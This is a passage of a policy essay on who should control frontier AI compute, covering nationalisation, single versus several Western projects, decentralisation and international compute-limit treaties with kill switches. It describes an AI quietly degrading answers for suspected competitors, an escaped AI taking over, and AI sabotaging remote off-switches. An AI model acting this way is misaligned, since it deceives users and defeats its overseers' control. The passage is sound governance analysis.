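
The licensed companies could also offer the partnership's models to their own customers. Belfield stresses that nobody would ban private developers from training frontier models, but a developer that could never buy the newest chips would gradually fall behind. He accepts that the plan would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to one.

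Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He put the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. It came second to a national project on security and last on feasibility, where private projects came first. These rankings are his own judgements, and the first place for legitimacy is open to doubt because, after considering voting systems like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Bank, he predicts that the United States would make the decisions and merely notify or consult the others. Allies would have a modest share of control. They could complain or leave, and those that make chips or chip-making machines would have some leverage.

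He argued partly that frontier AI would soon cost too much for companies. He estimated that the largest training run of 2030 might need a 5-gigawatt data centre, but Broadcom's plan for OpenAI and Anthropic involves more than four times that capacity by the end of 2028. The plan may fail, and the capacity would serve customers as well as training, but private investment has far exceeded what he expected. Sharing the cost with allies is therefore a weaker reason for a joint project than it was in 2024.

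Belfield thought full nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions, seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and the American government has had little experience in recent decades of running large industries.

### Calls for nationalisation

Some writers propose that the government take over AI companies if they fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) think the two companies may never be sustainably profitable, because models lose their value within months and open-weight competitors give similar ones away. If the markets abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders would have the government split each in two. The researchers would work in national laboratories under Congress, on civil-service pay, while local or regional utilities would run the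 data centres and charge regulated prices, as they do for water and electricity. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would also make public ownership a condition of any bailout, and argues that the public has a claim on AI because companies built it from humanity's collective work.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take control immediately, without compensating the owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs who "should get nothing". He sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or the owners rule. He proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' when national security requires it. The industry has told Washington for years that it is vital to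 national security, and he would use that claim to justify invoking the act.

Ackerman described the legal difficulties himself in an earlier essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and a year later Congress allowed the Act's power to requisition property to lapse. He concluded that a president might only be able to impose contract prices just short of confiscation, unless Congress restored that power or the Court reversed its position. Another obstacle is that the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. His plan also depends on a president with very wide emergency powers, which should worry anyone who shares his fear of unaccountable control.

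Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, is often counted among the supporters of nationalisation, though he is not a straightforward one. In June 2026 he predicted that nationalisation would become the mainstream view of the American left within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). In September he told CNBC that a company that builds something able to destroy a tenth of the world should face civil and criminal liability for it. He argued that no business can carry unlimited liability, so the AI companies would have to go to the government and say "Nationalise us, please".

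Karp's remarks, quoted at greater length in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, read more like a prediction and an accusation than the call for nationalisation that Mint reported. He suspected AI companies of hoping that the state would shield them from lawsuits. He was unsure whether the state should take them over, and warned that their value would collapse if it did. His book favours a partnership between the state and the software industry, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). He also doubted that an AI company would ever file to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that Anthropic did so in October, so the liability he described has not yet prevented such a filing.

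Ackerman and Karp arrive at public ownership for nearly opposite reasons. Ackerman wants to take power from the owners, while Karp thinks the owners may want to hand their risks to taxpayers. If Karp is right about their motives, nationalisation with generous compensation would benefit the companies, which is the outcome Ackerman most wants to avoid.

### One Western project or several

A government could supervise several private developers or merge them into one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought made the most careful comparison of these options when they analysed whether the West (by which they mostly mean the United States) should have a single AGI project. They say a government centralises development if it either merges all the projects or closes all but the leading one.

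A single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also set off the race to the top that Amodei hopes for, and it gives rivals a reason to examine each other's systems. A single project is therefore more fairly compared with well-regulated companies than with an unrestrained race.

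A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. It could pool all Western chips and move faster, and a larger American lead would leave more time to slow down once the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by centralising too, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow a large project. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

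One reader of the analysis argued that the main effect of centralisation would be to slow progress a great deal. In fusion research, this reader said, a faction that favoured one very large type of reactor won most of the funding and crowded out other designs. Another reader replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. A slower project would be a serious drawback for someone who mainly fears China and a benefit for someone who mainly fears AI.

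Forethought is confident that a single project would make power more concentrated. The project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct and no commercial need to sell its best systems widely. A president could also work more closely with one project than with five. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and Congress could limit what it was allowed to do. But a later government could reverse those safeguards, whereas a company with competitors has to serve customers to survive.

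The effect of centralisation on information security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend, more money and better access to state protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious, and a very large project might employ more people and occupy more buildings than several small ones. Forethought suspects that centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. It also thinks the government could secure several companies at once. A commenter objected that the group would then be only as secure as its least secure company, which is a fair point if the companies hold models of similar capability.

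Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power and the other benefits look too small to compensate. That guess depends on Forethought's estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) is below 10%. Someone who put the risk much higher could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer a single project. The guess also depends on regulation being able to restrain several companies, which became a little more plausible in September 2026, when rival chief executives supported a slowdown.

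The paper also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two developers can split the market and both make money. In its view, whether either arrangement is done well matters more than the number of projects. One design it favours has a central project do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. This resembles Belfield's partnership but gives the central project a narrower role.

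### Thierer's objection and the replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all of these ownership proposals. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and government stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. In his view, both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try many ideas and customers reveal which ones work. Officials who co-owned AI companies would instead have to choose the firms and technical approaches. He expects innovation, national competitiveness, free speech and freedom in general to suffer as a result, and would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

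Supporters can answer the objection about innovation by pointing to public research. Schneier and Sanders credit public laboratories with major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, and note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. These examples show that public bodies can innovate, but not that they would innovate as well after absorbing their private competitors. They are a better argument for a public laboratory alongside the companies than for nationalising the companies.

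Supporters of government control can also question how much market competition still helps people discover better ideas. Only a few companies can work at the frontier, so a start-up with a better idea needs help from one of them to test it at that scale. Even so, a handful of rivals will try different approaches, while a single public project might try only one. Schneier and Sanders would call some of that variety wasteful, since the companies spend heavily on training models that behave much alike.

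Thierer's objection is weaker against mild forms of government control. A law requiring every frontier developer to submit to safety tests would be close to the general rules he prefers. Licensing fits his view less well, because an official would decide case by case which model could go ahead.

Supporters of government ownership have answered objections about speech and freedom least fully. Millions of people now search, write and learn with AI, and a government that owned the models could influence what they read. Schneier and Sanders rely on congressional oversight, openness and regional control of the data centres to prevent this. But the government that owned the models would also enforce those limits, and Forethought says it has seen no plan nearly robust enough to stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful.

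## The case for spreading control of compute

Forethought's complaint about a single AI project was that nobody had designed checks strong enough to restrain it once it became very powerful. People who want to spread control make the same complaint about companies. They would prefer many independent holders of chips and models, so that no one holder's mistake decides the outcome for everyone else. Their argument has four steps:

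1. Nobody can reliably tell in advance who will use great power well.
2. Good custodians leave or become corrupt.
3. When power has many holders, the rest can correct one holder's errors.
4. Society should therefore divide control before any holder gets far ahead.

### Picking a custodian

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, defends the first step with an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy that could silently make its model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system, and reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks that many leaders of the frontier laboratories are thoughtful and serious, but he was bothered by Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

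Mark Zuckerberg gives a more radical reason for distrusting any single custodian in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the manifesto he published in August 2026. He argues that people want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' even if it meant well. If he is right, even a perfect test of character would not help, because no custodian could satisfy everybody.

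The first step is hard to dispute, but it applies to many holders as much as to one. If nobody can identify good custodians, some of the many will be bad. If each of ten holders independently has a 10% chance of abusing its power, the chance that at least one will do so is about 65%. Spreading control therefore makes some abuse more likely, so it is worth doing only if each abuse does far less harm than abuse by a single holder would.

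The fullest defence of the second step is in The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They object to every plan that would centralise AI for the sake of safety, including Aschenbrenner's government project and a global regulator proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. They argue that such plans create an enormously powerful authority and then rely on it to stay benevolent or dissolve itself. Their main historical example is the Soviet Union, where the dictatorship was supposed to be temporary and the state to wither away, but Stalin used the centralised power for terror. They also cite Robert Higgs, an economic historian who argued that the powers governments gain in a crisis tend to outlast it.

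These examples don't show that every custodian will abuse its power. Britain, for instance, scrapped its wartime identity cards in 1952. The essays' economic argument is stronger. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work. If AI does that work instead, they have less reason to look after people, much as governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, and it could affect well-meaning rulers as well as cruel ones.

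However, many holders would have the same incentive. Ten companies that need no workers have little more reason to care about the public than one such company. The argument therefore supports giving ordinary people some control of their own much more than it supports dividing control among a handful of large firms.

### Correcting one another's mistakes

Zuckerberg supports the third step with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong. If everybody had one, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about hacking. If only one party had superhuman hacking ability, it could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to secure their own systems.

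Opposing lawyers can check each other because a judge applies the same rules to both and can enforce the verdict. Without a court, making both sides stronger might only make their fight more destructive. Hacking is a better example, since people can repair their own software without anyone's permission. Zuckerberg says that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident.

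Faults are also easier to find in open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in July, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Konwinski likewise describes safety as error correction, citing medicine and aviation, where people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. But somebody must also be able to act on what critics find. Regulators can ground a faulty type of airliner, but, as the letter concedes, nobody can recall an open-weight model.

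Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has thought harder than most supporters of decentralisation about what happens when correction fails. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not require trust in a central authority. He calls this programme "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". His examples include pocket devices that detect new viruses in the air, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, and software whose security has been mathematically proved.

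He defends each part of the programme by asking what would happen without it. If decentralisation comes without better defence, attacking is easier than protecting, which creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then ruling permanently. Centrally controlled defence fails when the central authority is itself the problem, and he cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Decentralised defence without technological progress gives up enormous benefits and lets anyone who secretly keeps developing technology get ahead.

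For Buterin, then, people have to make the third step true. The Intelligence Curse proposes a similar order: first reduce the danger of catastrophe, then spread AI widely, then strengthen democratic institutions. Drago and Laine argue that anyone who cares about liberty should especially want defensive technology, because a disaster caused by AI would probably lead governments to centralise AI. Their plan could fail if powerful AI spread before the defences were ready.

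Zuckerberg also accepts that equal access isn't enough. He writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers, including more compute and in some cases more advanced models. He also wants leading laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early. This would help the police against criminals but make it harder for citizens to check the government, which he also wants them to do.

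### The deadline

The fourth step works only while holders of compute are roughly matched, because they can't correct one that has pulled far ahead. Zuckerberg thinks the leading companies are close together now because rivals copy innovations within months. But an interview with Buterin by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours raised the possibility of a sudden leap. Whoever first found an algorithm that made compute a hundred times as effective might use it to find every other improvement first, and then take over everything.

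Zuckerberg suggests in his manifesto that a self-improving AI system could get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else with a fraction of the world's compute. He proposes that frontier laboratories and cloud companies build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

Spreading control of compute works only if improvements in efficiency also spread quickly. If one system had 5% of the world's chips and used them a hundred times more efficiently than anyone else, it would have about five times the effective compute of everyone else combined, even if users directed the other 95% of the hardware. It would help a great deal if several laboratories achieved self-improvement at about the same time, which Zuckerberg also suggests might happen, but nobody can guarantee the timing.

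Drago and Laine also argue that an AI that escaped human control would find it harder to take over a world in which many others had capable AI, unless AI self-improvement is extremely fast. In that case, they accept that the priority is to stop anyone from creating a rogue system, which is an argument for fewer developers.

Hardware trends also make it harder to divide control of compute early. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed. More intelligence has so far required more data, power and chips in ever larger data centres, and the essay warns that concentration could be the default. Leicht adds in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that supporters of decentralised AI face incentives that currently favour incompatible systems, and urges them not to underestimate the politics.

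Even Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of decentralisation, wants a form of central control in reserve. In an emergency, he would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The approval would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured company or army. Buterin would try legal liability first, and he regards both measures as temporary because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The three bodies would have great power because they could stop nearly all AI, though they could not use the chips for their own purposes.

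### Access without control

The July manifestos were part of a wider dispute about whether it is safer to spread AI or contain it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* contrasts Huang and Zuckerberg, who fear a small group of gatekeepers, with Amodei and others, who fear that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. But Huang and Zuckerberg want to spread different things, and neither approach would do much to divide control of the largest stocks of chips.

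Zuckerberg promises what he calls personal superintelligence, an AI agent that works for its user around the clock. Billions of people would get a free version, and those who wanted more compute would bid for it in a continuous auction. Meta would train the leading models, build the capacity, run the auction and presumably decide how much of its compute to sell. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone’s hands* says that access will not give users control over the infrastructure, the safeguards or the limits. The auction would also let people with more money direct more compute.

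A simple test of whether users have control or only access is whether they could carry on if the company refused to serve them. Users of Meta's agents could not. Two of Zuckerberg's promises would still give them more independence than most customers have. He says Meta will align each agent with its user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits, and will offer a private mode in which even Meta cannot see the user's information. That would be a big change from August, when, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its assistant, although it had recently added an incognito mode.

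Open weights pass the test because a developer cannot stop people from running a model they have already downloaded. Meta said in August that it was releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer and would soon release a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. But Meta still chooses what to release next. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that Zuckerberg had suggested a year earlier that the risks of superintelligence might require more caution. If Meta became cautious again, people would keep the models they had but gradually fall behind.

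Zuckerberg also writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He has given Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. But in the same passage he calls Meta a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the shareholders' votes can replace directors who defy him. The board's new power also concerns releases, so management still decides how to allocate compute.

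Huang's letter goes further than Zuckerberg's manifesto in one respect, because its signatories want organisations to adapt models to their own needs, keep control of their data and run the models wherever they choose. The signatories also ask policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, but they do not propose any limit on who may own the largest clusters. Under their proposals, many organisations would control finished models, but a few would still decide what the next frontier model should be.

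Both men's companies would benefit from what they propose. Meta's advertising business brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the company's compute. A personal agent that knows its user's goals could be very valuable to that business, though the private mode would limit what Meta could learn. Zuckerberg's manifesto uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never uses the word "advertising", according to a count by PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers. Nvidia sells chips, so every organisation that runs its own models is a potential customer.

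Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. It adds that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which seems questionable in Microsoft's case because it offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. OpenAI signed later, according to Fortune (2026). These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they may help explain why Zuckerberg would share the use of Meta's data centres but not their ownership, and why Huang would open the models while Nvidia goes on selling the chips.

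### A research commons and a share for everyone

Konwinski proposes a research commons that would let independent researchers work at the frontier of AI. It would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He argues that universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, but that their researchers have little access to the systems built on those ideas unless they join a private laboratory.

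Konwinski's model is the early internet. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong reasons to close it, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the basic technology open to anyone. The comparison fits ideas better than compute, because anyone can copy a communication protocol at almost no cost, while Konwinski puts the full cost of training a frontier model in the billions. He admits that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards approaches the laboratories overlook.

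If it worked, the commons would add an independent holder of compute, which Zuckerberg's plan would not. Its researchers would have real control only if they had a say in allocating the machines, and Konwinski's essay does not settle who would allocate them. In Garrido-Merchán's qualitative assessment, existing public compute programmes in the United States and Europe share this weakness, monitoring the use of their machines well but giving users little power to change the rules. A public programme can therefore relieve a shortage of compute without making decisions about it more democratic. Konwinski also has a commercial interest in open research. He co-founded Perplexity, an AI search company that signed Huang's letter and would benefit from better open models.

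The Intelligence Curse comes closest to proposing control by everyone. Drago and Laine distinguish power that people own from power they borrow, and want individuals and small businesses to own as much of the AI economy as possible. Their proposals include running models on local machines, training models across many separate groups, helping people keep control of their data, and adapting models to individual users. At first, AI would make people more productive and give them time to build skills and property. Later, as human labour became less competitive, each person's AI agents would use that person's judgement and knowledge to earn them an income.

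Drago and Laine acknowledge that hardware is a problem for the plan. Good chips are expensive, and data centres make AI cheaper by pooling requests from many users. Someone with a chip at home would be more independent but would usually pay more for each answer. Drago and Laine suggest better tools for small clusters, and secure hardware that would keep a customer's work private in someone else's data centre. The data centre's owner could still switch that hardware off.

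They also rely on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot gather all the local knowledge an economy needs. AI could weaken that argument. A system that learns what a shopkeeper knows could help her compete, or it could let a distant head office run her shop without her. Drago and Laine want people to control their own data partly for this reason. According to MATS's *Luke Drago*, Drago also co-founded a business based on this idea, Workshop Labs, to build models aligned with individual users. It has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, according to the same page.

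### Decentralisation with a referee

Some activists would go further and move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues that this would not work. It is unclear who counts as a community, and the people who attend its meetings are often activists and professionals rather than a fair sample of those affected. Someone would also have to pay for compute, set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and a voluntary federation of communities would lack the money, expertise and legal authority to do so. He borrows Marx's objection to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that changing who owns production cannot decentralise it if the production process has to be centralised.

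Chalmers favours divided authority within a framework for setting boundaries and intervening. He draws mainly on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the arrangements that lasted, users made the rules, monitored one another and had several overlapping ways to catch violations. Many arrangements also had a higher level of authority. In eastern Spain, for example, local associations share out the water in each canal, and a tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral settles disputes between them.

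Chalmers would leave most decisions about how AI is used to bodies with relevant knowledge. A medical board could refuse to certify practices that relied on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public buyer could reject a system that failed professional standards. States, alone or together, would handle the few problems too large for these bodies, such as protecting the weights of frontier models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

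One reader replied that professions have their own interests. Ostrom's fishermen wanted both to catch fish and to preserve the stock, but taxi drivers asked to judge driverless cars might call them unsafe to keep their jobs. The overlapping authorities Chalmers recommends would help, since no profession would have the only say, but they could also give several groups a chance to block something useful.

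Garrido-Merchán also draws on Ostrom, but he sees Proudhon as one of her intellectual ancestors, whereas Chalmers sees him as an opponent. Garrido-Merchán considers five resources that people could hold in common: data, compute, models, shared knowledge and energy. In his view, sharing only one is fragile because someone can regain control through another. For example, a community might jointly govern an open model but still depend on a few companies for the chips to train its successor. He uses the term "openwashing" for describing such arrangements as open when they leave power in the same hands. He thinks lasting arrangements would have to combine several resources, with smaller institutions nested inside larger ones.

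*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes constitutional checks and balances among people, the state, businesses and advanced AI systems. It counts AI systems as a fourth actor because they already influence many important decisions, which does not require them to be conscious or to have rights. Like the American constitution, the framework would separate powers and divide them between levels of government, but it presupposes a liberal democracy. It would spread authority over AI without necessarily redistributing the chips themselves.

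Chalmers acknowledges the same limit. He writes that a handful of laboratories will control the most powerful models, however many institutions judge the use of AI. His medical boards and insurers can put pressure on a laboratory that wants to sell to hospitals, but not on one that keeps its best system for its own research. Only the higher layer could intervene in that case, which makes that layer powerful too. It would still be less dangerous than a central AI project if it could stop others from using their compute but had no frontier compute of its own.

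## The case for limiting compute for everyone or holding it jointly

The strictest proposals would create something close to a global authority that could stop others from using their chips but had no frontier compute of its own. Their supporters think it matters little who runs the most powerful AI if nobody can control it, so they would keep everyone below an agreed compute limit until somebody can. Other proposals would let development continue, but only on chips that many countries control jointly.

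### The argument for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would set such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their argument starts from how AI is made. Developers use an automated process to adjust a model's billions of parameters rather than writing its goals by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from the result how the model will behave in a new situation. A superintelligence could therefore end up with goals its makers never chose, whether the makers were a careful company, an elected government or a research commons.

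MIRI's team cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The team calls a 10% chance unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% is the respondents' judgement, not a measurement, and the comparison leaves out what the world would lose by limiting compute if the fears were wrong. Still, even a 1% chance of extinction is far more than any regulator would accept from a power station.

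A halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment, war and concentrated power, so people who don't fear misaligned AI might support one too. But one country can't do it alone. MIRI estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

### How the treaty would work

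The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council. Both would have to agree before the council took any new step, and either could veto any decision by the coalition's technical body.

The treaty limits training runs by their total number of operations, because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. It also limits the chips that anyone may run without supervision:

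| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any smaller training run | Above 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

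These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24. People could keep using all of these models. MIRI's team set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because it made the great powers scrap ships they already had. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe.

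The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Hobbyists could therefore run small experiments without permission, but a banned training run on a legal cluster would take too long to be practical. The rule would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

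Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, bring them into declared sites and give the technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. The country would update the register every 90 days and ask permission before moving any of the chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips of this kind.

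Inspectors would also have to find out whether the chips were serving customers or training a model. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun calculations to check that the owner had reported them honestly. They could also restrict the links between chips, which would hamper large training runs much more than everyday use. If they still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

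For training runs that needed approval, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing. The developer would show the technical body all its code and data and could use only techniques from an approved list.

That list is part of a wider restriction on research, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit is normally a bad idea. They see no alternative, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and so would steadily weaken any limit on operations. The treaty would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

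That reasoning is weaker now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up the building of the next AI, and interviews with people won't reveal what a company's AI agents have been working on. Scher and colleagues had already written that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive measures.

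The vetoes that the United States and China hold on the council are another weakness. In an emergency, the technical body's director could lower a limit at once, but only for thirty days. After that, either country could restore the old limit by refusing its consent. The limits have to fall as algorithms improve for the treaty to work, but the two countries with the most to gain from higher limits could each block any lasting reduction.

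If a country broke the treaty's rules, the others would start with dispute resolution, diplomacy and sanctions. If it persisted, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work, which might include disabling its data centres. Gathering the chips in known places would make that easier. Countries outside the treaty would face a near-total ban on buying AI chips and could be targets of the same measures.

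MIRI's team compares this system with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. A treaty against superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

### A ceiling that rises

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a plan that would let AI keep improving under supervision. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, because the American and Chinese governments step in. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the text, describes the main steps:

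1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones.
2. They move the chips into licensed data centres that both can inspect.
3. Existing companies go on training models there, up to a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as able as the most brilliant people. Under heavy guard, those systems then help to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

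Kokotajlo gave more detail in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a single world regulator. Companies would publish their research methods so that others could catch up. Each side would also be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, either because they had remote kill switches or because they were in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada). If the deal collapsed, both sides would resume the race with roughly as much compute as they had at the start, instead of ten or a hundred times as much.

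Kokotajlo's team rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the team expects such a pause to collapse within years or decades, and to give secret projects more time the longer it lasted. Arms control has a mixed record. American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026. A rising limit would also keep the open projects ahead of a secret one, which would eventually catch up if the limit were fixed.

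MIRI's best answer is that nobody knows how high the ceiling can safely go. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, above the 10% that MIRI's team calls unacceptable. He defends the plan as the least bad one he knows, and it would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers could not solve the problem.

### One organisation with many off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in 2026, would put far more compute under joint control. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute into a few monitored sites, the only places where anyone could develop the most advanced AI. Member states would use the models for approved purposes, and later regain control of more chips under quotas that reflected population and need. If a state broke the rules, the organisation would cut off its access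 to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary compute.

A body with that much power could become a tyrant, and the strategy includes several checks against this:

- The organisation could use advanced AI itself only for a few purposes, mainly making AI safer and strengthening defences.
- A large minority of member states could impose a pause in AI progress against its wishes.
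- A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off compute remotely, so that no majority could protect a dangerous project.
- As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the data centres, which would stand far from cities for that reason.

The constitution is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive, a council of national ministers and a parliament that could dismiss the executive.

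With a 30% threshold, a corrupt leadership would have to win over, frighten or deceive more than 70% of the members to keep its machines running. That would be hard for a would-be dictator. But governments would hold the switches, so if most of them wanted to use AI to control their own citizens, the switches would not stop them.

The checks also work only if the organisation can't disable them. It would have the world's most capable AI, including at hacking, so it would be better placed than anyone to sabotage a remote switch. Bombing doesn't depend on software, but only a few states could bomb a well-defended site, and the strategy itself warns that conflict over AI could turn nuclear.

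States might also hesitate to use a working switch, because once their economies ran on AI, switching it off would hurt them too. A determined minority could threaten to switch it off to extract concessions. Unlike Buterin's all-or-nothing emergency switch, the multi-sovereign version lets states punish selectively, which makes it more useful against cheating but also more tempting to abuse.

The checks would probably stop a crude takeover by the organisation's own staff, especially if engineers installed and tested the switches before the chips arrived. I expect the checks would do much less to stop the largest members from slowly capturing the organisation.

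### Who watches what the chips do

Critics of the milder plans also fear that enforcement would create the concentrated power it is supposed to prevent. The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A would let governments tap the data centres that run nearly everyone's AI. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, that could expose almost everything they do. Plan A would have companies delete some users' conversations at once, but it would guarantee this for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with a cap of 100 billion for compute without this protection. The plan would also ban new open-weight models after 2030, which would remove the main way for people to use strong AI on their own machines.

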